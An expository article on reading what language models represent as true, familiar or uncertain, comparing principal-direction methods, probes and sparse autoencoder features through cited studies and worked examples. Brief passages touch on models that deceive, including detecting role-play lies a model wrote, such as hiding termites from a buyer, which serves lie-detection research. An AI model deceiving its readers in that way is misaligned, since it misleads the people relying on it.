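# Reading what a language model knows and how sure it is: principal directions compared with sparse autoencoder features

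## What is being read, and the two ways of reading it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It computes these probabilities through a few dozen layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers, called activations, carry information that the model's answers do not always show, such as whether a statement is true, whether an answer is right, whether a name is familiar, and how uncertain the next word is. Researchers read this information in two main ways. The first is to look for a few directions in the space of activations, either with principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding the directions in which data vary most, or by contrasting true examples with false ones. The second is to train another network, a sparse autoencoder, to break each activation into a handful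 of parts from a very large dictionary, and then look for single parts that respond to, say, unknown people.

It is hard to tell from separate studies which method better tracks what a model believes, because any two studies are likely to differ in several ways at once. They may use a different basis (a direction that mixes all the numbers, or a sparse set of features), look for a different signal, or differ in whether they use labels to find it. If a sparse feature found without labels does worse than a direction found with them, the sparseness may not be the cause.

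Both methods usually work on the residual stream. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector, and every layer reads that vector and adds its output to it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the next-token prediction depends only on the last token's vector in the last layer, so the model has to move everything relevant there. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Below, $x$ is the vector at one token and one layer.

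### Four quantities that go by the name of knowledge

A statement is true if it matches the world. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) apply the word "truth" only to factual statements, and they chose statements simple enough that the model very probably understands them, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". The model processes a sentence that someone else wrote while the researchers examine its activations, so it need not assert anything itself.

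Correctness is a property of the model's own answers. It is judged by an outside standard, regardless of the model's internal state, so a lucky guess counts as correct.

Familiarity is a relation between a model and an entity. To measure it, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for attributes of basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a model may guess an attribute of a player it has never encountered, or get the tested attributes wrong for one it knows well.

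Output uncertainty is a property of the model's probabilities alone. The usual measure is entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i ,$$

which is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. An even split between two answers gives 1 bit, a split of 95 to 5 about 0.29. It matters whether $i$ runs over answers or over tokens, because a model can be settled on an answer and still undecided about how to begin the sentence.

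Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and wrongly answers "Sydney" with probability 0.95. A detector for uncertainty would miss the error because the entropy is low, and a detector for unfamiliar names would miss it because Australia and Sydney are both familiar to the model. The model's activations may represent "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, in which case the model has learned the misconception. They may instead represent it as false, in which case the model repeats a common error that some layer already distinguishes from the facts. A direction that separates true statements from false ones would catch the error only in the second case.

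A statement's probability can also fail to match its truth in less contrived cases. For plain statements about which country a city is in, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the log-probability that Meta's LLaMA-2-70B gave it. The correlation was −0.63 for the same statements with "not" in them, because the model gave "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A direction that tracked likely text would therefore look like a truth direction on the half of these data without "not". As a control, they built another dataset of non-factual text that ends in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely.

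For grading a reading of any of these quantities, a common measure is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s^+>s^-)+\tfrac12P(s^+=s^-).$$

If two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means good separation but with the sign reversed. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can reach an AUROC of 1 on both cities and chemistry yet need a different cut-off for each.

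### When an internal state counts as a belief

A signal can separate true statements from false ones without being a belief. Sceptics such as Murray Shanahan have argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that what a system was optimised for doesn't settle how it does the job. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and humans track the truth, at least in some domains, as a means to it. They consider it an empirical question whether language models also track the truth, and are open to the answer being no.

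Herrmann and Levinstein want to look inside the model because the ordinary ways of measuring belief fail. An experimenter can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by offering a dollar if the claim they pick is true, but a model cannot receive the dollar and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, inspect and edit every number in a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four conditions for counting an internal representation, together with a procedure for decoding it, as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

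Accuracy requires that what we decode be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. If a model has beliefs worth mentioning, their truth should explain part of its success. This condition is weaker than it looks because the test set can include only settled questions, and on those many other properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and believed by most Westerners. Herrmann and Levinstein had shown in earlier work that negation exposed one such coincidence in probes that other researchers had selected for accuracy alone.

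Coherence requires that the decoded beliefs roughly obey logic and the probability axioms, that a rephrased sentence get the same value as the original, and that the method also work on compound sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Testing coherence doesn't require knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer cannot be confident both that it is and that it isn't. Here too, properties other than truth can meet the requirement, since "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as "this is true".

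Uniformity requires one decoding scheme across subjects. If a model stored truth along a single axis but flipped the sign between geography and arithmetic, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two schemes. Their reason for requiring uniformity is pragmatic, since a representation that works only where the answers are already available is of little use for finding out anything new. They concede some weak evidence against uniformity, since Marks and Tegmark had found truth directions that differ between plain statements about cities and negated ones. *Truth is Universal* (2024) likewise reports that when negated statements are included, truth is represented in a two-dimensional subspace rather than along a single direction. Herrmann and Levinstein also allow that better tools, such as sparse autoencoders, could change what uniformity looks like.

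Use requires the model to draw on the representation, as one draws on a belief, when it works out what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. Somebody pushes its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, because it gives at least some protection, that is evidence of use. This condition is generally the hardest to check, because nobody has a full account of what the model does with a belief. For example, a model that aims to deceive its reader also does better with true beliefs, but its output looks quite different from an honest model's.

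The umbrella case is an example of steering. In its plain form, one adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs,

$$x\;\rightarrow\;x+\alpha v ,$$

and watches whether the behaviour changes. Steering tests something that no AUROC can, since a direction may separate examples perfectly without the model ever reading it. It is also a blunt instrument. Ferrando and colleagues, for instance, chose additions about twice as long as the residual stream vector itself, and a push of that size might disturb a model in any direction, which is why they compared the results with ten randomly chosen directions.

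### Reading with directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with mean $\bar x$ and finds the unit vector along which they spread out most:

$$v_1=\arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\frac1n\sum_i\big(v^\top(x_i-\bar x)\big)^2 .$$

After $v_1$, each component solves the same problem among directions at right angles to all earlier components. The method uses no labels. To read a new activation $x$, we subtract the mean $\bar x$ and project the result onto a component $v$, which gives $v^\top(x-\bar x)$.

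A variant uses pairs of statements that differ in truth and as little as possible in anything else. It subtracts the activations within each pair, $d_i=x_i^+-x_i^-$, and finds the leading direction of the differences. *Representation Engineering* (2023) describes a version that normalises the differences, takes their first principal component $v$ as a "reading vector", and then uses the labels to choose its sign, since $v$ and $-v$ solve the problem equally well. The steering toolkit *EasySteer* (2025) chooses the sign by projecting the positive and negative examples onto $v$ and flipping it if the negative examples score higher on average.

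Whether the pair method counts as unlabelled depends on how the statements in each pair are ordered. If the true statement always comes first, the data already contains the labels. If the order is random, the researcher has used only the fact that the two statements differ in truth value, and still needs a label at the end to choose the sign of the direction.

The difference in means uses labels openly and does not need pairs:

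$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^- ,$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations of true and false statements. With paired data it equals the average of the $d_i$. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that this is the best single vector for carrying negative examples over to their positive partners, if one measures the misses by squared distance. The proof is short, because the constant that lies closest to a set of vectors in this sense is always their mean. In their experiments they steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards seven behaviours, such as accepting correction, and scored it on multiple-choice questions. For accepting correction the difference in means reached 90% accuracy, a trained classifier's direction 82%, PCA on pair differences 68% and PCA on the pooled activations 62%. The difference in means came first on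 all seven. These figures concern behaviour under steering, though, and a direction that steers poorly may still read well.

A dense probe is a classifier that labelled examples train on the whole activation vector, usually by logistic regression:

$$P(\text{true}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top x+b)}} .$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels. The probe can use any regularity that improves the fit, which is both its strength and the standard criticism of it. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where it finds the wrong direction even on clean data. If truth lies along one direction and an unrelated property lies along another that is not at right angles to it, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. The resulting vector classifies well but no longer points along the truth direction, while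 the difference in means still does. Multiplying the difference in means $\theta$ by the inverse of the within-class covariance applies the same correction and gives linear discriminant analysis. The best vector for classifying can therefore differ from the best estimate of the direction in the model.

### Reading with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds activations out of a dictionary with many more entries than the activation has dimensions. An encoder computes how active each dictionary entry is, and a decoder adds the active entries up:

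$$a(x)=\sigma(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=a(x)W_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. In the version that Ferrando and colleagues used it keeps a value only above a learned threshold, while the TopK version keeps the $k$ largest. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active entries,

$$\mathcal L(x)=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|a(x)\|_0 ,$$

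where $\|a\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries and $\lambda$ sets the price of each. (TopK fixes the number instead of pricing it.) A feature is one entry of the dictionary. It has an activation value $a_j(x)$, which says how strongly it is present in this text, and a direction, the $j$-th row of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is what one adds to the residual stream in order to steer with it.

An SAE can be trained without labels, but finding a particular feature in it nearly always requires them. Ferrando and colleagues computed, for every feature in every layer, how often it was active on known entities minus how often it was active on unknown ones, and kept the features with the largest difference. This selection from thousands of candidates uses labels, though less heavily than fitting every weight of a probe does.

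| Method | Basis | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on pooled activations | dense | none, except to interpret a component and fix its sign |
| PCA on pair differences | dense | pairing always; the order within pairs in some versions; the sign |
| Difference in means | dense | yes |
| Dense probe | dense | yes |
| SAE feature | sparse | none to train the dictionary; usually some to choose the feature |

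Projection onto a direction can be positive or negative, so one axis can have "true" at one end and "false" at the other, whereas the activation of an ordinary SAE feature is never negative. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that an SAE therefore either uses two features for a two-sided concept, such as one for "male" and one for "female", or represents only one side. Consistent with this, Ferrando and colleagues report separate features for known and unknown entities. Having separate features is not obviously a defect for reading beliefs, because it distinguishes the absence of "true" from the presence of "false". Both features can also be inactive, which an axis can show only as a value near the middle.

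Zhu and colleagues removed the restriction by keeping the activations with the largest absolute values, positive or negative. On four language models, they report that this method gives better reconstruction than ordinary SAEs and matches or beats the labelled difference in means on probing and steering tasks. The advantage in reconstruction may depend on details of training. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the two-sided version cut the error by 30 to 40% on synthetic data but did worse than plain TopK on activations from both real models it tested.

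### A worked example

In a simple example, only two coordinates of the activations matter. The first is topic, with variance 100. The second is truth, which is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. There are equal numbers of each, so its variance is 1. The two coordinates are independent and at right angles.

The first principal component of the pooled data is topic, which accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99%. Truth comes second because there are only two coordinates. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, it would come after every property of the text whose variance exceeds truth's variance of 1. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports a similar problem in Llama-3.1-8B. The first two components of the model's activations separate true from false statements about cities when all the statements follow one template. On open-domain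 claims, true and false statements overlap in every layer, which the paper attributes to wording and syntax dominating the variance.

If we pair each true statement with a false one on the same topic and subtract, topic cancels and every difference is exactly (0, 2), which lies entirely along truth. But PCA first subtracts the mean, which is also (0, 2), so nothing remains and the leading component is undefined. Im and Li note this for the idealised case in which every pair differs by the same vector. Real pairs never match perfectly, so PCA does return a direction, which is in a way worse because it can be the wrong one. If the leftover topic varies between pairs with a variance of 0.25, the centred differences have variance 0.25 along topic and none along truth, so PCA returns topic.

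Any of three simple changes fixes this. One can skip the centring, or shuffle the order within pairs, so that the differences become (0, 2) and (0, −2) and truth has a variance of 4. One can also centre each pair on its own midpoint, as one of the *EasySteer* variants does, which leaves the points (0, 1) and (0, −1). The failure comes from how the differences are ordered and centred, so a reader cannot tell whether it occurred if the method is reported only as "PCA on the differences".

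The difference in means gives (0, 2) on the paired data. Without pairs, differences in topic cancel only on average. With 100 true and 100 false statements on random topics, the topic part of $\theta$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{100/100+100/100}\approx1.4$, against a truth part of 2, so the direction could easily be about 35 degrees off. With 10,000 statements in each group, the standard error falls to 0.14. A dense probe does well even on the small sample because it is fitted to separate the groups, and only truth separates them. If the true statements happened to be mostly about cities and the false ones mostly about chemistry, the directions from both labelled methods would partly reflect topic.

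Whether an SAE represents truth here depends on $\lambda$, the penalty for each active feature. Truth accounts for only 1/101 of the variance, so a dictionary that omits it can still explain 99% of the variance, which looks excellent. The way to include truth with the smallest penalty is to set the decoder's offset at −1 and add a single feature that contributes 2 whenever the statement is true. This removes a squared error of 1 per statement, and the feature is active half the time, so adding it lowers the total loss if $\lambda/2<1$. With two features, one for true statements and one for false, one would always be active, so adding them would lower the loss only if $\lambda<1$. With a moderate penalty, the SAE therefore represents falsehood by the absence of a "true" feature, and with a heavy one it represents neither truth nor falsehood. An SAE can thus miss truth for much the same reason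 as PCA does, because both methods favor directions that explain more variance and truth explains little. The SAE's advantage is that it has thousands of features, so some can represent small signals, whereas truth would have to outrank larger signals to appear among the first few principal components.

### Massive activations

In real residual streams, the largest source of variance is often massive activations rather than topic. These are enormous values that a few coordinates take on at a few token positions, and they can be mostly independent of the input. Early feed-forward layers write them, and they create attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of the model's attention whatever the text is about. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured their effect in the middle layers of ten models. The first principal component held 70%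 of the variance in Gemma-2-9B, 97% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. PCA over all tokens of such a model recovers little besides the attention sink.

The same component flatters the SAE. Add to the worked example a third coordinate with variance 10,000. A dictionary that captured this coordinate and missed both topic and truth would still explain 99% of the total. Delisle and Tan express the effect in a formula. If the first component has a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

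$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the first component}}{\text{unexplained share overall}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w_1} .$$

In their Qwen dictionaries, the ratio was about 890. These SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

The features themselves can also vary between training runs. A single direction $v$ can be rebuilt from one feature that points along it, or from two features that lean away from it on opposite sides, $\cos\theta\,v+\sin\theta\,u$ and $\cos\theta\,v-\sin\theta\,u$, whose sideways parts cancel. TopK does not penalize using two features instead of one, and almost any $u$ will work, so each training run produces a different set. Removing one feature from such a set breaks the cancellation, which damages the model's predictions and makes the feature look important. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features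 ranked most important had no counterpart in a second SAE trained on the same data, compared with about 27 of 50 features drawn at random. Researchers who select features by their effect on the model may therefore select features that are specific to one training run.

Delisle and Tan fix this by subtracting the first component before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recur between runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the first component fell in every model, by a third in Qwen. Penalizing the size of the activations, which discourages the detour, also made the features agree between runs. Some published dictionaries don't need this fix. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the public collections of SAEs that Ferrando and colleagues worked with, the median error outside the first component is only 2 to 5% higher than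 the overall figure. In the collection for Qwen models, it is nearly a hundred times higher unless the extreme tokens are filtered out first.

Studies of true and false statements partly avoid the problem on the PCA side too, because they tend to take one activation per statement, at or near its end. In Llama-3.1-8B the massive values are mainly at the first position, and excluding that position reduces the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7% even without the first position, so this precaution does not work for every model family.

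Setting aside the first component also let Delisle and Tan compare the two kinds of basis on equal terms, with 64 coefficients per token for each. In GPT-2, the next 64 principal components left 54% of the remaining variance unexplained, the best 64 components chosen separately for each token left 36%, and a standard SAE left 14%. The SAE is clearly better at describing activations in general. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, it still left about a quarter of that variance unexplained, which is many times larger than a signal as small as truth in the worked example.

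## Directions found by principal component analysis in true and false statements

In most text, truth accounts for too little of the variance for PCA to find it. Marks and Tegmark made its share large by writing statements that differ in little else. Each of their main datasets uses one template and one topic, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" or "x is larger than y". They added negated versions of the city and Spanish statements, a "smaller than" version of the number comparisons, and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or". The sets range from 354 statements about Spanish words to 1,980 for each kind of number comparison.

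A probe could still mistake other patterns in the data for truth, such as learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. To prevent this, the researchers used each country in false statements about as often as it occurs in the true ones. They also kept all numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, because when the data included small numbers, the top principal components mostly reflected the size of the numbers.

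Marks and Tegmark chose which activations to read by patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Their prompt gave two labelled examples and then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran LLaMA-2-13B on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", saved the residual stream, and copied one vector at a time into the Chicago run. Vectors at the city name moved the answer towards TRUE, presumably because they carry the city. Vectors at the end of the prompt, which encode the answer, did too. Vectors at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it also had a large effect. Marks and Tegmark took these to hold the statement's truth value, and read layer 15 at the full stop. When they read the last word instead, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, regardless of whether the statements were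 true.

The PCA used the statements alone, without the examples and the question, so the model was not prompted to judge truth. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, the top two components separated true from false statements in the datasets built from templates. The first component from the city statements also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including more varied ones from earlier work.

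### Axes that disagree

The direction from false to true sometimes differed between types of statement. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction for "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, they shared a direction. In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty", rather than by truth. The directions for city statements and their negations changed similarly across the layers of the 13B model, from opposite in early layers to perpendicular around layer 12 and aligned later.

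Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model also represents something like close association, as between Beijing and China. Association correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones. If association varies more than truth, PCA on each dataset will find association, and the two axes will point in opposite directions when each is read from false to true. If truth varies more, the axes will agree. If both vary a lot, the axes can be at right angles.

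On this account, training on statements together with their opposites should cancel the association, and it did improve transfer. Marks and Tegmark compared the difference in means with logistic regression and with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels and looks for a direction that puts statements with opposite truth values far apart. The three methods transferred about equally well in the two larger models. After training only on the two number comparisons, each classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly. Probes trained on non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings did worse than chance on some datasets in which true statements are improbable, so the factual probes must have picked up something besides the plausibility of the text.

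### Changing the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark then added each probe's direction to the activations of false Spanish statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and asked the model to label the statements. Let $D$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE})-P(\text{FALSE})$. For false statements, the effect of the intervention is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}} .$$

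A value of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and a value of 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. The measure for true statements is the same, with true and false swapped.

| Training data and probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
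| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The difference in means has a clear advantage in the 13B model and a much smaller one in the 70B model. Part of this advantage may come from using a longer vector. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's direction so that adding it to the average false statement raises that probe's score to the score of the average true statement. The difference-in-means vector is then the full difference between the two averages, while the logistic regression vector is only the part of that difference that lies along the probe's weights, which is shorter unless the two directions coincide.

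The fourth row is harder to explain, because a direction from text with no truth value changed the verdict on false statements nearly as much as the truth direction did. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, but they say they cannot fully explain the result. A successful intervention on these statements is therefore weaker evidence for a truth direction than it would seem from the first row alone.

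### Why a probe trained on plain statements fails on negated ones

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler worked out the effect of negation in *Truth is Universal*. They used six topics, among them chemical symbols, animal classes and inventors' home countries, each in plain and negated form, and read layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct at the final token. They approximate the activation of a statement as

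$$\hat a=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the statement's dataset, $\tau$ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and $p$ is +1 for plain and −1 for negated. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones. Both come from a least-squares fit that needs the truth labels and the polarity labels.

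For plain statements, the step from false to true is $2(t_G+t_P)$, so a probe trained on them alone learns roughly $t_G+t_P$. For negated statements the step is $2(t_G-t_P)$. Along the learned direction, a true negated statement therefore scores higher than a false one by

$$2(t_G+t_P)^\top(t_G-t_P)=2\big(\|t_G\|^2-\|t_P\|^2\big).$$

If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are equally long, true and false negated statements both score zero, so the probe cannot separate them. If $t_P$ is longer, false negated statements score higher than true ones. For example, if $t_G=(1,0)$ and $t_P=(0,2)$, a true plain statement lies at (1, 2) and a false one at (−1, −2). The probe direction is (1, 2), so they score 5 and −5. A true negated statement lies at (1, −2) and scores −3, while a false one lies at (−1, 2) and scores 3.

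When the training data has equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the contributions of $t_P$ cancel and the difference in means is $2t_G$. On topics left out of the fit, $t_G$ separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC close to 1. The AUROC of $t_P$ was close to 1 on plain statements and close to 0 on negated ones. The threshold for negated statements is still slightly different, so Bürger and colleagues' classifier, TTPD, also learns a direction for the presence of "not" and uses it to shift the threshold.

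TTPD reached 93.9% accuracy on unseen topics, logistic regression 94.6%, the difference in means 92.2% and CCS 84.8%. The order changed on lies that the model wrote in role-play, for example as an estate agent hiding termites from a buyer. One of the researchers sorted 208 replies by hand and kept only the 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful answers. TTPD classified 94% of these correctly and the difference in means 90.5%, while logistic regression, the most accurate method on unseen topics, fell to 79%.

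PCA finds this plane only after the truth labels are used to prepare the activations. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues first subtracted each dataset's mean, which removes topic and sentence form. They then averaged all the true statements in a dataset into one point and all the false ones into another, which removes nearly everything unrelated to truth. After these steps, two components explain more than 60% of the variance. The same two components explain about 10% in the raw activations.

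The top two components explain 60% of the variance, but they would explain at least a sixth whatever the data were. With equal numbers of true and false statements, centring makes the two averages of each dataset exact mirror images, so the 24 points from twelve datasets span at most twelve dimensions. The result still supports a shared structure, since the two components match $t_G$ and $t_P$ with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. Compound statements and German translations added no third large component. After Bürger and colleagues removed the plane, true and false city statements were still separable along a direction that did not transfer to other topics.

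### Layers and models

The lengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$ change from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a logistic probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on plain city statements classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated city statements, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 and recovered in the middle layers.

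This is what the formula predicts. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues chose in a closely related model, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, whose share was falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's computation. The same sequence would explain why Marks and Tegmark saw opposite, perpendicular and then aligned axes in successive layers of LLaMA-2-13B.

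Whether a probe trained on plain statements also works on negated ones seems to depend on how capable the model is. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with four kinds of probe, six topics and eight Llama models. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned 70B model. They argue that earlier failures on negation were due to the models rather than the probes, and the choice of probe did make little difference in the more capable models. Simple probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, against 1.0 on the trained model, so they could not create a truth direction where there was none.

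Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success and read only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, or 13 in the instruction-tuned version, which is about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Transfer there should be close to chance, so four successes out of six are weak evidence about transfer at a later layer. The trend across models is suggestive, but some of it may reflect how far each model's processing had progressed by the chosen layer.

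In a smaller model, negation can make an unlabelled method fail completely. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, uses the leading direction of the uncentred differences between paired statements. This method needs labels only to write the pairs and to set the direction's overall sign.

On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction found from plain statements scored 0.981 on other plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. When Vicidomini mixed plain and negated pairs, the leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$, which flips with negation, and only 0.157 with $t_G$, which does not. PCA found $t_P$ first because it was the larger of the two in that layer. A labelled estimate of $t_G$ still separated the negated statements at 0.954, so the layer contained this information even though PCA ranked it second.

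### Facts to look up and answers to work out

The statements so far require the model to recall a fact or two. Poulis and colleagues added arithmetic with one to three operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", and counting claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on one-step sums separated true from false city statements with an average AUROC of 0.96. This is strong evidence for a direction that isn't specific to geography or even to recalled facts.

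Probes transferred poorly to harder versions of a task. A probe trained on counting claims about two cities scored 0.57 on claims about five, while a probe trained on the five-city claims themselves scored 0.82. The drop began at three cities; with two, the model can check whether both are in the given country without counting. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic. The probe's direction accounted for 17% of the variance in plain city statements, but only about 1% in five-city counting and 0.5% in three-step arithmetic, so PCA would have been unlikely to find it in the harder tasks.

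These failures may occur because the model has not worked out the count by the time it reaches the full stop. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the model's own answers, so they cannot rule this out. Their harder statements are also longer, which may affect the scores. A low score on such a claim therefore doesn't show that the model treats it as false.

The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a city statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction was nearly at right angles to the one found without them. Differently worded questions gave similar directions, and under most of them the arithmetic probes transferred even better to facts. With the question but without "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the original. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence also moved the direction, though by less.

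### Statements that are neither true nor false

A single axis has no obvious place for a statement the model has no information about. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object to the assumption that no such place is needed. They also object to assuming that real-world labels match what the model knows and that the truth signal is always at the last token. They wrote true, false and "neither" statements about city locations, medical uses of drugs, and word meanings. The "neither" statements are about invented things, for example "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They tested 16 models from four families, with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

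sAwMIL first trains a linear classifier on whole statements, using every token and assuming that at least one token in each positive example carries the signal. It then picks the highest-scoring tokens from the part of the sentence that settles its truth value ("Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia") and trains a second classifier on single tokens. The method combines three such classifiers, for true, false and neither, into one. A final calibration step returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, so the output can also show uncertainty.

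Probes trained only on true and false statements often put the "neither" statements confidently into one of those two classes, even with the same calibration. sAwMIL did better and transferred better between the three subjects. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that its "true" and "false" directions were not opposites. The two directions together had an effective rank of 1.93, where 1 means a single axis and 2 means two directions at right angles.

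That measurement is weaker evidence against a single axis than it seems, because each classifier separates one class from the other two. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at (0, 1.73). True and false statements are then exactly opposite each other about the origin, but the direction from the average of the other two classes to "true" is at 120 degrees to the corresponding direction for "false". Two directions of equal length at this angle also have an effective rank of 1.93, computed in the usual way from the entropy of the singular values. The agreement may be a coincidence, but adding a third class is enough to produce a figure of this size.

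The classifier for the third class, "neither", may also be detecting unfamiliar words rather than a truth value, because every "neither" statement contains invented names and the others do not. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need checking against more natural cases of ignorance. A claim about what a famous person ate on a day when nobody recorded it would be a better test, since the name is familiar but the answer is unknown.

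Their steering results also differ from the earlier ones. They shifted the activations just before the country name and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct name than that of a random one. On their standardised scale, the effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL, 0.41 for TTPD and 0.16 for the difference in means, which had performed best in LLaMA-2-13B. However, Marks and Tegmark had intervened after the statement was complete. Before the country name appears, the statement is not yet true or false, so the two experiments may measure different things.

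### One direction against a full probe

Vicidomini measured how much better a probe on the full activation does than a single candidate truth direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The comparison used 45 pairs of common facts, 250 pairs from CounterFact (a collection of often obscure factual claims), and 250 pairs that mix CounterFact with TruthfulQA (a benchmark built around common human falsehoods). All scores below are AUROCs on pairs not used for fitting.

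| Statements | One direction | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed 32% of 200 CounterFact prompts. Vicidomini concludes that the truth signal is concentrated in one direction for facts the model knows and spread over many for facts it doesn't, so the single direction falls further behind as the share of facts the model cannot produce grows. The first two rows give little support for this, because their gaps differ by 0.011 and Vicidomini puts the sampling error of a score from 250 pairs at 0.022. The large gap in the third row comes from mixing two kinds of material, which Vicidomini also recognises as a separate effect.

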